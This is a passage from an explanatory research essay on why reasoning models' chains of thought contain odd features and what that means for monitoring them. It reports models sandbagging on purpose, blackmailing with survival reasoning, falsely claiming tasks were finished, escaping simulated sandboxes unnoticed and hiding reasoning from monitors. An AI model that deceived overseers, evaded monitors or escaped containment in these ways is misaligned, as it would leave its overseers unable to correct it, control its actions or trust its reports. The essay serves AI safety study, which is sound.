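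In another test, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases where the reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and left the reasoning as it was. If the reasoning had no effect on the decisions, they should have flipped, but 85% stayed the same. That figure fell to 75% when the model could add more reasoning. It fell to 37% when the researchers also deleted the second half of the original reasoning, because the model could then write a new second half to suit the new nationality.

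Nationality can therefore affect the decision in two ways, directly from the application or through the slant of the reasoning. When the reasoning is missing, the model can often rely on the direct route. When the two conflict, it mostly follows the reasoning. A researcher could therefore call the reasoning a vestige after only removing it, or essential after only testing cases of conflict.

One commenter argued that the swap was unnatural and that the reasoning was just a convenient place to store a decision the model had already made. The commenter argued that longer or more varied training would teach the model to ignore the reasoning. Arditi replied that they had wanted to see what models naturally learn in this setting, and that this model did learn to use the reasoning that way.

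A joint ablation would help separate the routes. Researchers could let the model write its reasoning, then hide the applicant's nationality before it decides. If it still followed the rule almost perfectly, the reasoning would be enough by itself. They already know that the direct route alone gives 74% to 81%, and that the model could only guess with both routes closed. More generally, if removing either of two features lowers the score by one point but removing both lowers it by 30, each is probably a backup for the other. Finding no effect from removing a single feature can't rule this out.

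Backups can also appear later in the same text. Macar and colleagues found that if they removed a sentence from the blackmail reasoning, the model often wrote something similar further on. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing, and counted the attempts. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were gone after one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the decision to blackmail. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more.

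Before the researchers dealt with these repetitions, all sentence types had looked about equally important. They caution that their method examines only the text, so it can't rule out a concern for survival that the model doesn't write down. The bans on "wait" have a similar limitation, since a model that can't write any of Ding and colleagues' eight expressions can still write "let me check that".

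### One quirk, four replacements

Suppose a model solving chemistry problems writes a 40-token passage in private shorthand that a chemist can work out. A researcher runs 10,000 continuations of each version. The numbers here are invented.

| What stands in the passage's place | Success | Effect of the shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| The original shorthand | 80% | |
| Nothing | 68% | +12 points |
| 40 dots | 72% | +8 points |
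| What the model writes when it resamples without shorthand | 77% | +3 points |
| A plain English version of the same length | 81% | −1 point |

The model does 12 points worse when the feature is deleted, but the drop alone doesn't show why, because deletion removes both the meaning and the extra tokens and also leaves unfamiliar text behind. Filling the gap with dots recovers 4 of the 12 points, so up to a third of the drop may have nothing to do with the content. The other 8 points suggest that the content matters, unless the dots themselves do some harm.

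Only the comparison with resampled text bears on further training. At this point in the reasoning, shorthand scores 3 points higher than what the model would otherwise write, so rewarding right answers would make shorthand more common. The shorthand passages may score higher because they contain better chemistry, not because they are in shorthand.

Plain English does at least as well as the shorthand. The standard error is about 0.6 points, so the 1-point difference could be chance, but a large advantage for shorthand is very unlikely. The passage seems to be useful for its meaning rather than its odd wording. A developer who made the model write this step clearly would probably lose no accuracy, provided the model could produce the plain version itself. If the chemist corrected a mistake while translating, the comparison would be biased toward plain English.

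Someone who reported only the first number could conclude that the quirk added 12 points, and someone who reported only the last could conclude that it was useless. These conclusions would be about different features, because deletion tests the whole passage and paraphrase tests its wording.

### Present use and past selection

None of these comparisons would show how the shorthand arose, because the five success rates could be the same whether the model copied the style from human notes or developed it through RL.

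Filler shows especially clearly that a feature's effect on answers doesn't establish where the feature came from. The numbers from 1 to 300 affected Opus 4.5's answers, but Greenblatt supplied them, so the model's training isn't needed to explain why they were there. A null result doesn't establish a feature's origin either, since a phrase that has no effect now may have earned reward earlier in training.

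## When the evidence conflicts

Removing a phrase from a finished model's reasoning may change nothing, even though the model's checkpoints show that the phrase spread because it earned reward. A vestige should produce both of these seemingly contradictory results. Other conflicts come from experimental errors, such as a faulty server or badly chosen replacement text, and checking for these first saves a lot of work.

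### A procedure in four steps

Before explaining a quirk, a researcher should confirm that it comes from the model by running the same prompts on at least two servers and comparing both accuracy and wording. Checking the servers' labels is not enough. In the discussion quoted in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose recalled that some companies' copies of R1 produced readable reasoning, but he had filtered them out because they were labeled as compressed. The copy he kept was apparently compressed too. Sampling settings also matter, since Jose found that illegible text was less common when the software picked unlikely tokens less often.

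The next step is to measure what the feature does now by replacing it. This takes fairly little work and shows whether to trace the history of the wording, the meaning or just the extra tokens. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* also aims to distinguish faults in a CoT, but a diagnosis such as post-hoc rationalization describes only what the reasoning does now. Reasoning that merely justifies a decision today could be left over from reasoning that once produced such decisions, or it could never have influenced them.

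To establish the order of appearance, the researcher repeats the replacement at the checkpoint where the feature began to spread. The researcher compares related models last, because shared quirks are weak evidence until we know which models learned from the same text.

| Category | Replacing it in the finished model | Replacing it when it began to spread | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Success falls | Success falls | Unrelated models with similar tasks may develop it too |
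| Exaptation | Success falls | No change for the present use | Some relatives have the feature without the use |
| Vestige | Little or no change | Success falls | Less capable relatives may still need it |
| Unused by-product | No change | No change | It appears wherever its cause does |

If they work perfectly, the two replacement tests can separate all four categories. Without early checkpoints, an outsider can only narrow the answer to adaptation or exaptation if the feature helps now, or to vestige or by-product if it doesn't. A habit that spread by chance looks like a by-product in both tests, but repeated training runs won't reliably reproduce it.

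### An example with numbers

Real tests are noisy, so it helps to work with probabilities. Imagine that a model often writes "close the ledger" shortly before it answers. Every number in this example is invented. Before any tests, a researcher gives each category a starting probability, then updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(category | result) = P(result | category) × P(category) / Σ P(result | c) × P(c)

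The sum in the denominator runs over all four categories. In the first test, replacing the phrase in the finished model makes no difference. A by-product would give this result 90% of the time, so its term is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The four terms add up to 0.58, so the new probability of a by-product is 0.36 / 0.58, or about 62%.

| Category | Starting probability | Chance of no effect now | After finding no effect now | Chance that it helped early | If it did help early | If it didn't |
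|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 30% | 10% | 5% | 90% | 14% | 1% |
| Exaptation | 10% | 10% | 2% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Vestige | 20% | 90% | 31% | 80% | 76% | 9% |
| By-product | 40% | 90% | 62% | 5% | 9% | 88% |

The early-checkpoint test would now change the classification most. If the phrase helped when it began to spread, the probability of "vestige" rises from 31% to 76%. If it didn't, the probability of "by-product" rises to 88%. Picking the most likely category would be right 62% of the time before this test and 84% after it.

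By contrast, the researcher could check whether an unrelated model uses the phrase. If the chance of finding it there is 50% for an adaptation or a vestige, 40% for a by-product and 30% for an exaptation, the probability of "by-product" would be 57% after finding the phrase and 66% after not finding it. "By-product" would be the best guess either way, so the researcher would still be right 62% of the time.

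The early test is informative because a vestige is 16 times as likely as a by-product to have helped early (80% against 5%). If the test shows that the feature did help early, even a researcher who started out thinking a by-product ten times as likely as a vestige would slightly favour the vestige. The comparison with the unrelated model is less informative because its ratio is only 1.25.

The 14% left for "adaptation" after a positive early test covers the possibility that the phrase still works but a backup hides its effect. A joint ablation would be the right follow-up. The calculation assumes that the two tests can't go wrong for the same reason. If the same badly chosen replacement text distorted both, the second result should count for less.

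### Three thought experiments

The procedure is harder to apply when a feature does more than one thing, or does different things in different places. In an example of the first case, a model that repeats "marble" thirty times before answering gets 80% of sums right, compared with 70% when it has to answer immediately. Thirty dots also give 80%, so the improvement comes from the delay rather than the word itself.

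Whether training selected the repetition depends on what the model would otherwise have written. If it would have answered immediately, writing "marble" earned more reward, so RL made it more common, even though any other word would have worked. If it would have written thirty other tokens, RL did not favor "marble" on average. The delay is therefore best classified as an adaptation and the choice of word as an accident. A researcher who asks about "the marble habit" without separating the two will get conflicting but correct results from deletion and filler tests.

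Changing the number of repetitions would be a good further test. If success peaks at around thirty, and the model writes more repetitions for harder sums, the length looks like what biologists call special design. If the model writes thirty whatever the sum, the number may be another accident.

In the second case, a model always writes out a step that is redundant on easy problems and necessary on hard ones. Suppose 90% of the test problems are easy, and removing the step lowers the success rate on the other 10% by 40 points. The average effect is only 4 points, which a small experiment could miss. A researcher who used only easy problems would find no effect and might call the step a vestige.

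The step therefore needs separate classifications for hard and easy problems. On hard problems, it is an adaptation if it was already helping when it spread during training. On easy problems, it is a vestige if earlier checkpoints needed it there. If earlier checkpoints never needed it on easy problems, it is a by-product of training on hard ones, which carried over because the model uses the same weights for both.

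Which problems count as easy also varies from one model to the next. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that are better at predicting text can also solve harder problems without writing any reasoning. In tests by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out its working that would take a strong maths-competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A step that an older model needed may have no effect in its successor, so researchers need to repeat the ablation for each new model.

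In the third case, an older model writes "tally" before every intermediate result, and removing the word changes nothing. Developers then train a newer model on the older one's text. Because "tally" always comes just before a result in that text, the newer model learns to start its calculation when it reaches the word. Removing "tally" makes the newer model fail.

The word "tally" is an exaptation for solving problems, because it began as a by-product in the older model and became useful in the newer one through imitation. If RL then makes the newer model write "tally" more reliably, that improvement is a secondary adaptation. The history has to start with the older model because, in the newer model's RL checkpoints alone, the word is present and helpful from the beginning, which matches an adaptation.

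Some of the failure after removing "tally" may just come from the unfamiliar gap it leaves in the text. To check, researchers could put another word in the same place, or fine-tune the model on a few examples without "tally". If either restores the model's accuracy, its dependence on the word is shallow.

### Is semantic drift the default?

In 2026, Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the study of metagaming, argued online with nostalgebraist and 1a3orn about what outcome-based RL does to a model's wording if nobody intervenes. They agree on quite a lot. Neither side claims that models invent a whole new language, and both think that o3's repetitive loops are probably useless. They disagree about whether we should expect words to change their meanings. Schoen's argument has four main premises:

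1. Outcome-based RL rewards the answer, so it gives a model no reason to keep using words in their ordinary senses. Human languages also drift when groups are isolated, and people's private notes become hard for others to read.
2. Word meanings did shift in o3 during capabilities RL, before its safety training.
3. Models from other companies have had related problems. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and gibberish increased in Meta's Code World Model.
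4. The readable models either had training that acted on their CoTs, as R1 did, or come from companies that haven't said whether they did this.

Schoen concludes that semantic drift is the default, and that a very tidy chain of thought should make us suspect that the developer trained the model to write that way. Even so, Schoen thinks there are probably ways to prevent drift that take few resources.

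nostalgebraist accepts that RL leaves the wording open, but thinks it can go various ways depending on the starting point and the details of training. This is a good reply to the first premise, because removing a constraint allows drift without causing it. As for o3, 1a3orn considers a term like "watchers" to be jargon, well short of a new language. Schoen answers that a change of meaning can mislead a monitor even if everything is still English.

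The evidence from other companies is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek used such a simple recipe for R1-Zero that nostalgebraist would expect it to resemble o3 if o3 were typical, but nostalgebraist remembers R1-Zero as much easier to read. Mixed languages and gibberish also differ from semantic drift, because a Chinese phrase can keep its ordinary meaning in an English sentence, and gibberish may have no meaning to shift.

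nostalgebraist's best argument concerns the training nobody can see. Schoen cited R1 as an illegible model on the strength of Jose's results, but when nostalgebraist said that R1 was readable, Schoen pointed to DeepSeek's countermeasures. If hidden training can explain every readable model, no CoT can count against Schoen's view. Training on the CoT doesn't reliably make it readable either, since OpenAI's safety training seems to have made o3's worse.

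Explaining odd features of reasoning text by how a model was trained invites a charge also made against biologists, that they tell just-so stories, because the text is often the only evidence for the hidden training that supposedly explains it. But companies could publish how they trained their models, while biologists can't go back and watch a giraffe's ancestors.

Schoen's strong reply is that the other side also explains things after the fact. Anyone can blame a strange model on some flaw in its company's training, but that wouldn't have predicted the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex. nostalgebraist said the words were what one would expect from OpenAI, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. Schoen also distinguishes fine-tuning on example CoTs, which OpenAI did with o3, from rewarding a model for CoTs that a grader likes. The distinction is reasonable, but it means "pressure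 on the CoT" explains little until we know which kind a company used. Jose, after accepting the problems with his own evidence, still thought that Schoen's claims held up "pretty well".

How much readable models count as evidence depends on how common hidden training on CoTs is. If nearly every company trains on CoTs, both views predict mostly readable models, so surveying more models won't help decide between them. If only half do, Schoen's view predicts many more models with strange CoTs than people have found.

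The disagreement is also partly about words. Schoen counts Anthropic's use of older models' reasoning to start new models as training on the CoT, while nostalgebraist calls it a good starting point. They could agree on everything Anthropic did and still disagree about whether Claude is an exception to the default.

Each view rules something out. If words kept their meanings throughout a large RL run on hard tasks, with no training on the CoT and no inherited reasoning, that would count against Schoen. Claude becoming as illegible as o3 would count against the other side, since nostalgebraist has said that would be surprising. So would o3-like reasoning at several unrelated companies that had stopped training on CoTs.

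The closest experiment so far partly supports both views. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small base models on school maths problems. They trained each model five times with RL that rewarded only right answers, and five times to imitate worked solutions. They then had other models predict the answer from the opening part of each CoT, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the CoTs from RL were harder to follow, even when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

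Sullivan and Koller think drift happens when a model has to discover new behaviour. Before RL, the Qwen base model already reached the right answer on about 61% of the problems, though it often kept writing afterwards. RL raised its score to 79%, Llama's from about 8% to 23%, and Gemma's from 3% to 12%. Their hypothesis would help explain why only some models drift, but the comparison includes only one model that didn't. The small models may also have simply been confused. In one example, a model mixes up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could be a shift in meaning or an ordinary mistake.

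The RL-trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the copies trained by imitation. That looks more like random drift, which would differ between runs, than like reward favouring particular wordings.

The paper also proves that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, which sounds like strong support for Schoen's first premise. But it defines drift as

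LD(π) = E_x[D_KL(P_human(CoT, answer | x) ‖ π(CoT, answer | x))]

where x is the question and π is the model. This grows without limit as the model stops writing things that people sometimes write, including wrong answers. A model that reasoned in perfect English and never made a mistake would have infinite drift. So the proof doesn't show that readable wording costs accuracy.

A better test of the dispute would start with two copies of one base model and train only one of them on readable reasoning. Researchers would then put each copy through RL on hard tasks, with and without a reward for a readable CoT, and track what the words in the CoT referred to. The most useful runs would be those that start from the copy trained on readable reasoning and don't use the reward. Schoen should expect the words' meanings to drift in those runs, while nostalgebraist would expect the initial training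 to preserve them in at least some.

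## What each category means for reading a model's reasoning

Whether words keep their ordinary meanings matters most to a monitor, usually another model, that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. If the monitor flags a suspicious passage, the company can block the response, substitute a safer action or ask a person to investigate. How much the company can learn from a flagged passage, or from finding none, depends on what such passages do for the model.

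### Why hard problems force reasoning into the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring can work. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to (propensity), and they have to write it out when a task is hard enough (necessity).

The necessity argument depends on how information moves through a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. At each token, the model computes through a fixed number of layers, from bottom to top. Later tokens can use results from earlier ones, but only in higher layers. To send a result from the top layer back to the bottom for more work, the model has to write a token, which then enters as new input. A model with 100 layers can therefore do about 100 steps in a row before something has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory for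 longer chains of steps.

This shows that a long calculation leaves something in the text, but not that anyone can read it. To argue that people can, Korbak and colleagues point to the habits models learn in pretraining, which lead them to use words much as people do. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property: on hard enough tasks, Transformers must use the CoT as working memory, and by default people can understand it.

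It is unclear whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, such as a model copying itself to outside computers without anyone noticing. But lying takes very little thought. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models tasks that broken tools made impossible, and some models said they had finished. This was the only test of misbehaviour in which they found cases that their monitors had truly missed.

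Another gap is that the text a model needs may look innocent. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compares the model to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook but can still use it to write down train times. OpenAI has some evidence to the contrary. When it asked Astra to solve maths problems secretly while working on something else, a monitor told to look for irrelevant maths always noticed. But irrelevant maths is easy to spot, whereas the notes for sabotaging a program might look just like the notes for writing it.

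### Reading each kind of text

Suppose a model sabotages one task in 100. The table uses Bayes' rule and invented frequencies to show how much a passage should change a monitor's estimate of the probability that the model sabotaged a task.

| Passage | Appears in sabotaged tasks | Appears in honest tasks | Chance of sabotage if present | Chance of sabotage if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan the model needs to write | 90% | 1% | 48% | 0.1% |
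| A by-product | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| A vestige of earlier planning | 30% | 5% | 6% | 0.7% |
| A co-opted word, correctly understood | 60% | 2% | 23% | 0.4% |

Text that training selected because it was useful, and that the model still needs, is the best evidence a monitor can get. The model can't leave it out without doing worse, so its absence is also evidence. If a break-in would take pages of written planning and the model has written none, it probably isn't attempting one. A monitor should read such text for its content and act on a single clear statement. A developer who dismisses the text as noise because the wording is ugly loses this evidence.

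It also matters what training selected the text for. Training may have favored the long attempts that OpenAI's test-deleting model wrote because they reassured the monitor, so a monitor shouldn't take such text at face value. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that in ordinary chat models that reason only when asked, the reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the output.

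A by-product mostly causes false alarms. "Ok I'm going insane" would set off a monitor that interpreted it literally, but in o3's transcript it came from a loop of repeated words. The remedy is to measure how often a phrase appears in harmless tasks and discount it accordingly. The monitor should still read the surrounding sentences, since a real plan could follow a loop. Mistaking a by-product for a secret code wastes investigators' time, and if it happens often, they may stop taking alarms seriously. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms are tolerable where the model can easily try again.

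Meaningless text can still let a model do extra calculation. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to competition maths questions, and Astra's accuracy without written reasoning rose by about 12 points. A monitor can't read that calculation, but it can record how much filler a model writes and on which tasks.

Vestiges are more likely to give false reassurance. For example, an agent might write "check that the user owns this file" before every deletion. An earlier version used this check to decide whether to delete, but the current one has already decided by the time it writes the line. The line shows what the agent used to rely on and is only weak evidence that it checked anything this time, so the monitor should look up who owns the file. The same problem arises with a model that once had to write out its plans for cheating and can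 now cheat without doing so. A monitor that assumes the model still has to write them out will take a CoT without such plans as proof of honesty.

The opposite mistake is to call text a vestige because one ablation had little effect, and then ignore it when it still influences decisions. Someone might have made this mistake with the loan model's reasoning.

Co-opted words such as "watchers" are easy to miss because they can look normal. A monitor needs a glossary of them. People can build one by collecting examples of each word, working out what it refers to, and testing whether that definition helps predict what the model does next. They need to repeat this for each new model because the meanings may have changed. Guan and colleagues found that asking a model follow-up questions, and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them, substantially improved monitoring in many of their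 tests. This could also help with unfamiliar words, if the model explains them honestly.

### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. Guan and colleagues give the example of a perfectly honest CoT in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Their score for a model and monitor together is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

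A monitor's score is its true positive rate (the share of bad cases it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag). A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheats and clears 95 of 100 honest runs scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero.

This score is used because models misbehave at different rates. A more common measure, F1, combines the share of bad cases that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of bad cases and 99% of harmless ones. If half of all cases are bad, its F1 is 0.99. If only one in 100 is bad, half of its alarms are false and its F1 drops to 0.66, even though the monitor and the reasoning are no worse. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both situations. G-mean² is therefore better for comparing models, but it hides the false alarms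 that someone running the monitor would have to deal with.

The score also doesn't show which mistake a monitor is making. In the example that scored 0.76, the score would fall to 0.56 if false alarms from by-products cut the true negative rate from 95% to 70%, and to 0.57 if misunderstood words cut the true positive rate from 80% to 60%. The first problem needs a better filter and the second needs a glossary, so developers should publish both rates.

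To calculate either rate, researchers need to know what the model really did. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

- In an outcome-property test, the result reveals the behaviour. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.
- In a process test, people list every known way to solve a problem, and the monitor looks for one of them in the CoT when the answer is right.
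- In an intervention test, the researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.

Intervention tests are the hardest to score. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time by guessing, and 85% of the time when a hint recommends it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the answers that match the hint. A monitor gets a full true-positive score if it flags at least that share. But if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint accounts for 94% of the matching answers. A monitor with a full score could therefore miss the hint's influence in almost a quarter of the matching answers.

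### How o3 scores well despite its strange text

Guan and colleagues tested o3 and six other reasoning models, using GPT-5 as the monitor. Given the length of its CoTs, o3 was about as monitorable as Kimi K2 and a small DeepSeek model, and less monitorable than o3-mini and GPT-5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, even though Jose had found the reasoning of Claude models much easier to read.

Odd wording lowers the score only if it hides something the monitor needs. In one test, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. One CoT from this test includes "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." A monitor that finds this line can tell that the model chose a wrong answer on purpose, however many times the word "overshadow" appears elsewhere. A fluent CoT scores badly if it leaves out why the model chose C.

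Measurements taken during training also suggest that stranger reasoning text isn't necessarily harder to monitor. When OpenAI trained an early version of o3 with RL, its monitorability score rose at first and then stayed about level on average. Odd words became more common during o3's capabilities RL, so semantic drift doesn't seem to have hurt monitoring much there. An early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, however, became noticeably less monitorable midway through training. In both runs, the score tended to rise and fall with the length of the CoTs, presumably because a longer CoT gives a monitor more to find.

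One reason for caution is that all the monitors were OpenAI models, which might understand o3's vocabulary better than another company's model would. o3's score also fell in three of the simpler tests. In one of them, o3 had almost stopped showing the behaviour, so the score was mostly noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later released code with a filter for such cases. Scoring o3's CoTs with monitors from several companies, with and without a glossary of its odd words, would be a useful check.

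### How needed text turns into a vestige

The necessity argument applies only to tasks hard enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning, and that threshold rises as models improve. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the threshold as the time a person needs for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate without written reasoning. It was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and had doubled roughly every year since 2019 across frontier models.

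GPT-6 Astra is far above that trend. AISI's figure of about 40 minutes covers only maths. AISI had put Astra at 30 minutes in September and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems during training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran it on 37 sets of tasks from Redwood's study. It estimates that the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Redwood's study had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

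These estimates are rough, and the exact number of minutes means little. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few hard tasks to show where it fails. The researchers first calculated two and a half hours. They then added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got 19 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks that take people two to four hours. Its ability is also very uneven. It got a perfect score on multi-step lookups but only 15% on KenKen number puzzles. However, accuracy without reasoning on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, rose from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 55% for Astra, and that rise doesn't depend on how the time estimates are calculated.

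A step in a plan might take a strong student ten minutes. If a model can only manage steps of up to six minutes without writing them out, it will usually fail unless it writes this one out. Training therefore rewards the writing, which serves as working memory, and a monitor can rely on it. A model that can manage steps of up to 40 minutes will usually succeed either way, but it may still write the step out because it learned to from older models' reasoning. In that case the text is largely a vestige. The two transcripts could be identical, and both would score high on readability, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

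The change is gradual. At a limit based on 50% success, a model still fails half the time, so writing can still help a lot. With the ten imaginary sets included, Astra's limit for 80% success was only about a minute and a half. A secret plan with five steps, each working half the time, would succeed about 3% of the time, so writing would still make a large difference. But an agent on a long task may get many chances, and a failed attempt doesn't always leave a trace that a monitor would notice.

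The pressure on a model to write its reasoning down can weaken without anyone training against readable reasoning. Better text prediction is enough, and some changes in architecture add to the effect, according to OpenAI. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that capability without a chain of thought rises as perplexity, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text, falls, and asks all the leading companies to publish figures for both. Every developer wants a model that predicts text well, so ordinary progress weakens the pressure to write things down, much as fish stopped needing eyes once they entered caves.

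Architecture can weaken the necessity argument more directly. Astra uses some recurrent depth, which means it runs information through the same layers more than once before writing a token, allowing a longer chain of unwritten steps. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence and thinks recurrent depth has had little effect so far. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is larger than earlier trends would predict, so something else has probably changed too. Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning turned off.

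### When models can choose what to write

A model may habitually write text it doesn't need, and a monitor can still use that text. Korbak and colleagues call this tendency propensity. Monitors can depend on it less if the model can control what goes into its CoT, an ability called CoT controllability. Researchers measure this ability by giving a model a problem and a rule for its reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" when discussing genetics.

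Models used to be bad at this. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in its CoT 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. It also reports that control got worse with more RL and with harder problems, which was reassuring. But Astra followed the rules in 60.9% of its CoTs that were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At that length, GPT-5.5 had followed them only 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. OpenAI's November study now reports that RL and training on model-generated data can both increase control. The earlier result may have been true of the models and training methods of its time, but people designing monitors shouldn't rely on it now.

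AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting what they were told to omit, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, as 凤凰网科技 points out, so they don't show how often models do this in normal use. However, OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. In one of AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

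If CoTs stop being informative, monitors will have to rely on actions. AISI tested a monitor that looked only at actions by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments meant to limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

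*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report on these tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide.

### Why penalising odd text can backfire

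A developer who sees strange words in a CoT may want to train them away by penalising them. If the words are a by-product, this probably does little harm. If they have acquired a meaning, the model may learn to express the same thing in ordinary words, and people lose a term they had learned to recognise. If the words are part of a step the model needs, it may do worse, or it may learn to do the step without writing it. The penalty acts on the text and doesn't require the behaviour behind it to change. For the same reason, the fall in o3's metagaming after safety training was hard to interpret.

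Guan and colleagues trained two models to be less monitorable, to see whether their tests would detect the change. They rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its CoTs became much shorter, sometimes just a single filler word such as "Weasel", and its monitorability score fell sharply. They penalised the other for mentioning three topics, including cheating on tests. Its score fell slightly in one of 13 tests and hardly changed in the rest. So a narrow penalty doesn't always make a model less monitorable in general, although the researchers suspect the effect was small because the topics seldom came up in training.

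Selection can also act on CoTs when nobody penalises them. Korbak and colleagues warn that using a monitor to find and fix training tasks that reward cheating might put "evolutionary pressure" on CoTs over many training runs. Developers would fix the tasks where the monitor detected cheating and leave the rest. Later models would then learn to cheat mostly in ways that the monitor misses.

Developers can avoid some of this by changing which model they use. Korbak and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model, given more time to reason, could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was much easier to monitor. The smaller model costs more to run because it writes more text, but it likely needs a larger share of what it writes.

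### Rewarding text that informs the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward for CoTs that help predict what the model will do. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output o. The reward for the *i*-th pair is

r_i = (1/L_i) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

L_i is the length of the output, and π is the model's probability. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own CoT with how likely it is, on average, after all n CoTs for that prompt. Suppose there are four CoTs, and a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own and 20% after each of the others. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(0.80/0.35), or 0.83. If the answer has the same probability after all four, the reward is zero. Averaged over many samples, the reward estimates the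 mutual information between the CoT and the output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

A vestige therefore gets no reward, because the model would give the same answer whichever version it wrote. But an essential step can also get no reward. If all four CoTs contain the same correct step and lead to the same answer, swapping them changes nothing, even though deleting the step would make the answer wrong. The reward is higher for text that distinguishes one output from another, so it helps catch unusual behaviour but doesn't show whether a step was necessary.

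A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, such as writing "marinade" whenever it was about to cheat. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model when what it does after a given CoT differs from what a reference copy would do. Giving "marinade" a new meaning would change what the model does after writing it, and so incur the penalty. The penalty can't remove a private meaning that the reference copy already had, so readers would still need a glossary for a model with o3's vocabulary.

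They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they had trained to cheat on coding problems without a monitor noticing. The g-mean² figures here are calculated from their two rates.

| Version of the model | Cheats caught | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| After the new reward, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| After the new reward, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

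The version without the penalty has the higher g-mean², but Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with it because it causes few false alarms and solves more problems without cheating. Their choice makes sense where cheating is rare. If one run in 100 involved cheating, about 9% of the alarms would be right with the penalty and under 3% without it. Longer chains of thought don't explain the improvement, since a model rewarded just for writing more had only 3.9% of its cheats caught.

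In another experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered its average monitorability rating on GPQA Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new reward recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

Monitorability can improve under this method because the model starts to reveal what it was already doing, or because it switches to a different behaviour and its reasoning changes accordingly. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, so developers still have to test whether the old behaviour has gone. Even after the model was trained with the penalty, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheats. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its CoT. Their method uses no feedback from a monitor, which at least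 avoids teaching the model what a particular monitor looks for.

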